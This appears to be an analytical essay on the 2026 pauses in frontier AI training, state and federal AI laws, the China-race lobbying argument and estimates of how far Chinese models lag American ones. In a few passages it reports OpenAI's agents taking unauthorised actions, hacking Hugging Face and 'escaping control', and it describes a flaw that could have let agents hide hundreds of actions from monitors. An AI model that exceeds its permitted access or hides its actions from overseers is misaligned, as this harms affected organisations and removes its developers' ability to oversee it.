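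Anthropic's next pause was longer. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to make sure it would behave as intended. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

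UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments during the pause, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them. If they stay there after January, the move could slow Anthropic for longer than the pause does.

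### Why the companies stopped

OpenAI attributed its August pause to the Hugging Face breach and to evidence about Astra from its own tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI attributed the later pause to the September incident. These explanations fit the dates and the company's actions, since it spent both pauses working on the kind of security that had failed.

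Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the pauses. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered a loss might sue. A company worried about this would have good reason to pause training and to keep quiet about the motive. OpenAI doesn't mention liability in its posts about the pauses, so this is still a plausible guess.

The government was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed the inquiry on September 30, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it could have influenced every pause that followed. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the breach began in early September,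 too late to explain the August pause. Neither company has said that an investigation led it to pause training. A White House official described OpenAI's notice about Astra as voluntary.

Outside evaluators found serious problems but had no power to stop training. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI agents, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They published the finding on October 22, three weeks after training had resumed. OpenAI may have learned of the problems earlier and used the pause to fix some of them, but it attributed the pause to the September incident.

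Staff at both companies had asked for a slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Because they were asking for rules that would bind every company, OpenAI could agree with them and continue training.

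Individual employees went further. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads a team that tests whether its safety methods work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said the company had no plan yet for controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Two months later Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. Warnings like these may have influenced Amodei, but he needed little persuading because he had already called for a slower pace.

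The documents indicate that OpenAI stopped because its models had escaped its control and it needed to repair its systems, and that Anthropic's management chose to delay in November. None of the evidence shows that adversarial pressure caused a pause, though lawsuits and investigations may have made the incidents more frightening to executives.

Outsiders might still be able to bring such pauses about sooner. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. A law requiring earlier audits could have brought the first pause forward by up to two months. Unlike most of the pressure Ellen recommends, such a law would stop a developer while its models were behaving dangerously, and the developer would have its own reasons to cooperate.

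### What the pauses cost

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September it estimated that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year for two years, slightly less than its earlier estimate of 15. At 14 points a year, the score rises about 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 points in six weeks. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier.

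The index could not detect a loss of 0.4 points, because Epoch's scores for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, differ by that much between two editions of its tables. The estimate of 0.4 points also assumes that OpenAI made no progress for 11 days, but its researchers could still plan experiments and study earlier results.

Some of the new precautions may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running them. A ten-week training run that consisted entirely of running monitored models would therefore take 12 weeks on the same chips. Real training runs also include steps that need no monitoring, so the actual delay would be shorter, but it would recur on every similar run unless OpenAI bought more chips or found a way to monitor its models with less computing power. OpenAI also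 said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, while OpenAI's large training run was on hold. Anthropic unveiled Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the September pause, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Google announced its new leading model the day before OpenAI resumed, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), although few people could use it at first. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Astra had shared first place earlier that month with a score of 53.

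These rivals must have started building their models before the pause, since it lasted only a few days and training takes much longer. The releases show how many developers were already close enough to take the lead. OpenAI risked losing customers and prestige by stopping, even if the pause barely affected its technical progress.

### Short leads

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median holder of the top score on Epoch's index kept it for about seven weeks. Amodei similarly wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Seven weeks is therefore a reasonable first guess for *g*, the leader's head start, when pressure reaches only one American company. It is only a guess because the index records release dates, and a company may have had a better model internally for months.

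Suppose three companies are equally likely to be the first to build some dangerous kind of AI, and whoever comes second will be seven weeks behind. One of them now pauses for six weeks. If it was going to be first, the world gets the technology six weeks later. Otherwise the pause makes no difference, so the average delay is two weeks.

If the same company pauses for six months instead, it can delay AI worldwide by at most seven weeks, because by then another company has caught up. The average delay rises to two and a third weeks, so the extra four and a half months add about two days. But if all three companies paused for six weeks, they would delay AI worldwide by the full six weeks, unless another developer was close enough to overtake them.

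By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's new policy commits it to little. If Anthropic built a highly capable model and its lead was typical, its promise to delay would expire in about seven weeks, and perhaps sooner, since the promise applies only while the lead is "significant".

The calculation assumes that rivals neither speed up nor slow down when one company stops.

### An experiment with a simulated race

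In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people respond to a competitor's caution. They recruited volunteers online, paired them and told each to run a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and immediately earned the player more units. The race lasted for at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, compared with the one or two units available each round.

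A winner who had chosen Unsafe also risked losing all their earnings. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. People played about as safely when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict how they played.

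When the researchers looked for other patterns, the strongest they found was that players copied their opponents. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often.

The paper's evidence about falling behind is weaker than its title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, the effect of race position was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. The effect also seemed to reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so some patterns may be due to chance.

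If companies behaved like the players in the game, a visible pause might encourage a rival to be more careful, since the rival would see caution and have less reason to fear falling behind. But the company that paused might then be behind and tempted to cut corners to catch up, so the pause could do little for safety overall.

Unlike real developers, players in the game couldn't stop altogether. An Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm everyone. The players were also volunteers playing for small sums, without investors or enormous computing bills. The experiment modestly supports Grace's suggestion that players in a race may do whatever the others do, but it can't show how Google would respond to a pause at OpenAI.

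### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Amodei made the case at greater length in a September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

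Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

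This is a remarkable amount of agreement between competitors, but the only step Anthropic and OpenAI committed to does not itself slow anyone down. An evaluator can discover a problem that leads to a pause, as the companies' own audits did this summer, but the company still decides whether to stop. Later in September the leading American developers signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei thought that the strongest forms of international agreement were unlikely, and that democracies could slow down only so far because of their perceived need to stay ahead of China.

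Rosenbacke and colleagues accepted the executives' claim that nobody could slow down alone. They wrote that a company that paused by itself could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The pauses of 2026 suggest that this overstates the risk of a short pause. OpenAI released its most capable model within a week of restarting its large run. Anthropic delayed its next model in the same month that it sold shares to the public and raised $81.3 billion. A pause of several months would be much more dangerous for a company, because companies overtake each other quickly.

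In his November essay, Amodei called for federal legislation because voluntary measures would not bind every company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far an AI system could surpass human intelligence.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from advancing their own development faster than people can check them. He recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and investors who want new models quickly. If Anthropic alone waited 60 days and its lead over competitors was of typical length, a competitor would have a better model before the wait ended.

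## Laws on frontier developers and the argument that they help China

Congress has not passed the kind of federal law Amodei wants. California, New York and the European Union already have laws aimed at frontier developers, but these mostly require companies to publish their precautions and report accidents. None gives an official the power to stop a training run. Much of the industry still argues that rules like these would let China win.

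### What the laws require

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill, SB 1047. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold meant to catch the generation after GPT-4. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to such harm.

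The laws that followed are milder:

- California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers that train models above the same threshold and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.
- New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. It is similar, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million.
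- The EU AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

Illinois legislators took up a similar bill, SB 315, which would require safety reports.

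These penalties are small for a leading developer. At its February 2026 run rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 38 minutes. A penalty of 3% of annual revenue equals 11 days of revenue, less than a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement measured the same way.

The strongest power in any of these laws is over sales. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the developer could keep training and sell the model elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules, and released them in other countries. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would not have covered training, and the final version dropped it.

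California's law could stop training indirectly, because a developer that promised in its published framework to pause would violate the law by breaking that promise. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it, so a cautious legal department would leave out firm promises.

Even a law that halted training above a threshold might not stop all progress. OpenAI's o1, released around the time of Newsom's veto, improved because of reinforcement learning and more time spent on each question, rather than a much larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

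No public evidence shows that any of these laws has delayed the training of a frontier model. They are also very new. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that the European Parliament agreed to weaken and delay the EU's AI rules when Europe wanted to attract start-ups and get access to the newest American models. The delay mainly affected rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than the duties on frontier developers.

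### Why companies support some of these laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that if enough big states passed such laws, they would "de facto create a national standard". Axios reported that the companies would have preferred a federal law but could accept similar state laws.

Their support suggests that the laws place little burden on them. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which could have exposed it to lawsuits for enormous damages. Most leading developers already publish safety policies, so a duty to publish one changes little for them. Their support is only suggestive evidence, because a company might accept a burdensome rule that applied equally to its rivals, and Amodei has asked for rules that would slow everyone. But OpenAI would be unlikely to endorse a bill that it expected to delay its models by months.

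The industry's largest cost estimate for state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which calculated that overriding them would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and even if it is right, it doesn't measure whether the laws affect when a developer finishes its next model.

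### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026 the China argument helped to stop an executive order that would have been voluntary for AI developers. Trump administration officials drafted the order because they were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software, and which Anthropic had declined to release publicly. Under the draft, developers could give federal agencies access to a new frontier model up to 90 days before its release. The agencies would look for dangerous abilities and strengthen defences before hackers could use the model. The draft stated that it created no licensing requirement.

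President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21, and some technology executives were already travelling to the ceremony when he called it off. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning. Sacks had earlier told officials that he could live with the order. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which relays a Washington Post report, adds that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called. But Musk and Meta said that the two men spoke to Trump only after he had decided, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

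Sacks argued that companies would feel obliged to seek clearance whatever the order said, and that reviews could delay even small updates. He also thought a later administration might make the system harsher. White House officials replied that the order did not cover minor updates, and that a later president could write a new order anyway. Some also cited China as a reason for the order, saying it could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure if they weren't reviewed.

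Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary system that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on the models' hacking abilities. The lobbying firm BGR compared the drafts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable changes, one of which was the shorter period.

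Neither version would have done much to slow AI development, because both reviews come after the developer has trained the model. Suppose a developer finishes a model and plans 45 days of its own tests before release. A 30-day review could run alongside those tests without delaying the release. A full 90-day review would delay the release by 45 days, but the developer could spend that time training the next model. Chinese developers would also have to wait 45 days longer to train on the new model's outputs. Sacks's fear that a voluntary review might become compulsory was reasonable, but it was an objection to a future rule.

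In September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and Amodei had called for a slower pace, Trump again refused to slow AI development because of competition with China. Two weeks later he and six companies signed the White House accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who told Semafor that Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that he then drafted it himself. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign.

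The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It does not limit the pace of development, and no court can enforce it. The administration also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body covering developers of the most advanced models, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that work on the order has stalled.

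### The fight over state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to get the federal government to override them, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing the draft.

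The administration has had more success with direct pressure. A Republican legislator in Utah proposed a law much like California's, requiring safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A state House committee passed it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the senate. The legislator later won a seat in that senate by defeating an incumbent in the Republican primary.

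The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, first proposed to bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a summary of changes that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For anyone who wants delay, this change matters more than the bill's requirements, because a state could still try to pass a law with the power to stop training, though none has done so.

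Trahan's party won control of Congress that month. Public First, a group that is partly funded by Anthropic and favors stricter rules, spent more than $63 million on the election. Leading the Future, which is backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and wants lighter federal rules, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48.

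These win rates are weak evidence of what voters think of AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and that both groups largely stayed out of the general election. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts cryptocurrency and AI groups together and finds that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Most of the $250 million probably came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main group alone spent $166 million.

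The clearest contest over AI rules was a New York primary in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned gift of another $25 million to Leading the Future. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress in November.

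A federal law that slows AI is still unlikely before 2029. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and won full control of six more state governments, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

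### The race as a lobbying argument

AI companies have used China as an argument against regulation for years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, and three coauthors have traced the history of this argument, and one of them summarises it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz later said that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Sam Altman also used China to seek funding. In 2017 he told intelligence officials that China had begun a vast project to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

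*Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a 2024 opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, reports that Meta had given more than $85 million to the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". It also quotes Andreessen saying that policymakers who favored regulation changed their minds when he brought up China.

Companies use the race with China to argue for whatever policies they want. Anthropic cites it in favor of tighter chip export controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips abroad. OpenAI has cited it in asking for looser copyright rules and faster approval of data centers.

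Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The main evidence is that China's national AI plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy and never mentions AGI. Its latest five-year plan mentions general AI only as something to explore. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

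But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. A government's plan is poor evidence of what the country's companies will achieve, and a company that is behind can overtake a leader that has stopped even if it doesn't believe it is in a race.

Believing there is a race can also create one. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opened with a line about a race for "global dominance", and a participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the plan undercut people in China who were arguing for safety rules. In Grace's model, each side does best by copying the other, so if the US declares that it will never slow down, China has a reason not to slow down either.

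In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that abandoning safety rules would not help a country win the AI race, leaving aside whether the race is real. He says a lead gained by moving faster disappears within months because AI capabilities spread so quickly. Good regulation need not slow companies much, and may help them by reducing uncertainty about what the law allows. Unregulated models also give enemies better tools for propaganda, hacking and biological weapons.

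This is a good defence of regulation but a poor argument for using it to delay AI. If leads disappear within months, an American halt also delays powerful AI by only months. If good rules help companies move faster, the rules bring powerful AI sooner. The research Abiri cites on this point deals mostly with environmental rules, which may have little in common with a limit on training.

### Whether the argument is right anyway

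A company's motives do not settle whether it is right about China. A lobbyist who wants fewer rules would warn about China whether or not Chinese developers were close behind, so the warning is not evidence of how close they are. Advocates of safety face the same suspicion. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies have dismissed executives' calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving.

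The China argument is better judged by what a particular law would do. If China is eight months behind, as a Commerce Department analysis found for one leading Chinese model, a law that requires a safety report without delaying training would leave the American lead unchanged. A law that stopped American training for a year would let China take the lead after eight months. The argument is therefore very weak against the laws that states have passed but strong against a law that would greatly lengthen timelines. Supporters of such a law can't answer the argument by pointing out who paid for the advertisements.

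Even then, the argument holds only if a Chinese lead would be worse than nobody pausing, which depends on the danger. If nobody can control a sufficiently powerful AI system, it matters little which country builds it first. But if its makers can control it, they might gain great power over everyone else, and it would matter a great deal which country built it first.

Another argument against restraint doesn't rely on anything companies say. Governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but slowing the most advanced developers worldwide is much harder. An inspector can recognise a uranium enrichment plant, but a data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers. Countries will follow an agreement while it suits them, and the one that expects to gain most from breaking it has the most reason to cheat. Advanced AI could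 also bring new medicines and higher incomes, so voters and businesses would keep pressing their governments to abandon restraint. On this view, a government should prepare society for powerful AI and require the leading developers to be open about their work.

The first two difficulties apply mainly to treaties. An American regulator could inspect American companies without China's cooperation, but it could not make China do the same. The third is less decisive than it looks, since nuclear power also promised large benefits, yet American utilities stopped ordering reactors. This view recommends measures close to what California and New York have enacted, so the disagreement is over whether governments can go further.

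### When alarm leads to a race

A campaign to slow AI could speed it up. Campaigners usually try to convince governments that AI will soon be enormously powerful. An official who believes them might conclude that AI is too dangerous to build, or that America must build it first.

Suppose a government that pays little attention to advanced AI would allow modest rules that delay AI by three months. Campaigners then persuade it that AGI is near. If it fears the technology itself, it agrees to a treaty that delays AI by 24 months. If it fears China, it spends heavily on AI and brings it forward by 12 months. With these invented numbers, the campaign delays AI more on average than the modest rules would only if the chance of the second reaction is below about 58 percent. That chance would have to be lower still for the campaign to improve safety, because a government in a hurry would probably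 also take more risks.

A government that understood the danger better might decide that national security required restraint, since an uncontrollable system would threaten whoever built it. It would still need to be confident that China had stopped too. The worst case may therefore be a government that believes AI is powerful but doesn't see that it is dangerous.

After ChatGPT came out, senior officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it lasting dominance. They focused on keeping China from building it first, mainly by restricting its supply of advanced chips, according to Transformer. By slowing China, these controls may also have allowed a later American pause to delay AI for longer. Some of the people who shaped this policy had previously worked on catastrophic risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the danger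 of losing control of AI seriously in a widely read 2024 essay, but still called for a trillion-dollar effort to beat China.

Trump's advisers have mostly doubted that AGI is near, so it is unclear how they would react if they came to believe it was. Alarm about Mythos led to a voluntary review, which doesn't amount to either racing or serious restraint.

Campaigns about jobs, children and electricity bills carry less of this risk, because they give a government no new military reason to hurry. That is an advantage of Ellen's coalition. But if these allies settle for limits on the products companies sell, a developer could keep training more capable models for its own use, including to help build later models.

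## How closely Chinese developers follow American ones

If American developers stopped training, powerful AI would still arrive once a Chinese developer overtook them. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. But Chinese developers stay that close partly by copying, and they might slow down if American companies gave them nothing new to copy.

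### Estimates of the lag

Researchers usually take a new Chinese model, find the first American model that did as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two release dates. Some compare open-weight models with closed ones instead. This is nearly the same comparison, because the best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. The main estimates are:

- In May CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.
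- Later that month Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. In October 2025 it had put the lag at about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.
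- In October Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.
- In December 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gave six and a half months, across dozens of tests.

CAISI borrowed its method from school exams, treating 35 models as students and the tasks in 16 benchmarks as questions. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, choosing the values that best fitted the results. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. V4 Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

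DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or train on the answers by accident. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

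The post also warns that private tests can exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may run the models badly. Badly run models probably don't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. Epoch also puts the average gap at eight points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

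In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is programming the part of a website that users see. A week later, the British and American testers published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, K3 never wrote an exploit that took full control of its target, while the best American models averaged 20.

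The lag therefore varies a lot by ability. In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In ordinary programming, the gap matters less than it did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

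Chinese state media prefer to express the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Percentages like this are hard to interpret. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent in March on Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. A 39-point lead on this scale means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time, but it doesn't measure how many months the follower needs to catch up.

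### Following and leading

The estimates in months all measure how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Chinese developers may need a different amount of time to match today's American models. Predicting when they will catch up requires assumptions about computing power, staff and how much AI speeds up its own development. If American developers have stopped, the relevant question is how long Chinese developers would take to build something nobody has built before, which is even harder to predict.

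Copying a result is easier than finding it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, working from limited public information. Several developers likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. They already knew the approach worked, so they could put their effort into it.

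A leader has to try many approaches without knowing which will work. AI companies therefore use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs, and Chinese companies have far less of it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch doubts that inventiveness can make up for a tenfold disadvantage, because richer rivals also have talented researchers and can copy whatever others publish. Still, scarcity can make a developer inventive, and DeepSeek has devised notable methods of its own. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has suggested that the gap with American companies may actually be widening.

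China's other advantages probably don't make up for this either. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, goes through the usual candidates:

- **Staff.** Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn the extra power into useful computing.
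- **Data.** Developers in both countries train on much the same internet. Improvements increasingly come from later stages of training, which need specialised data that Chinese companies are only beginning to produce.

A Chinese developer that is six months behind on tests may therefore need much longer than six months to reach a new capability by itself. It may be even further behind unreleased American models.

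### What Chinese developers copy

Published research and experienced staff help Chinese developers, but Epoch notes that ideas and people move in both directions. Open-weight models now help American users at least as much as they help Chinese developers. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the same price. The output of closed models is the main thing Chinese developers get from American ones.

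Chinese developers use the outputs of American models for distillation. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges used for this purpose to more than 24,000 accounts used by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation by Chinese companies, and all three American companies considered it a breach of their terms of service. Anthropic decided for itself which exchanges counted as distillation, and it has a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

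Exchanges on this scale could help a lot. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude. About four billion are enough to distil R1. An Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97, and 62 percent on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 72. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored 34 percent on the science test, so distillation can't give a very small model all of R1's ability. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in general use, and a developer still needs its own reinforcement learning to train a model that reasons well in many settings.

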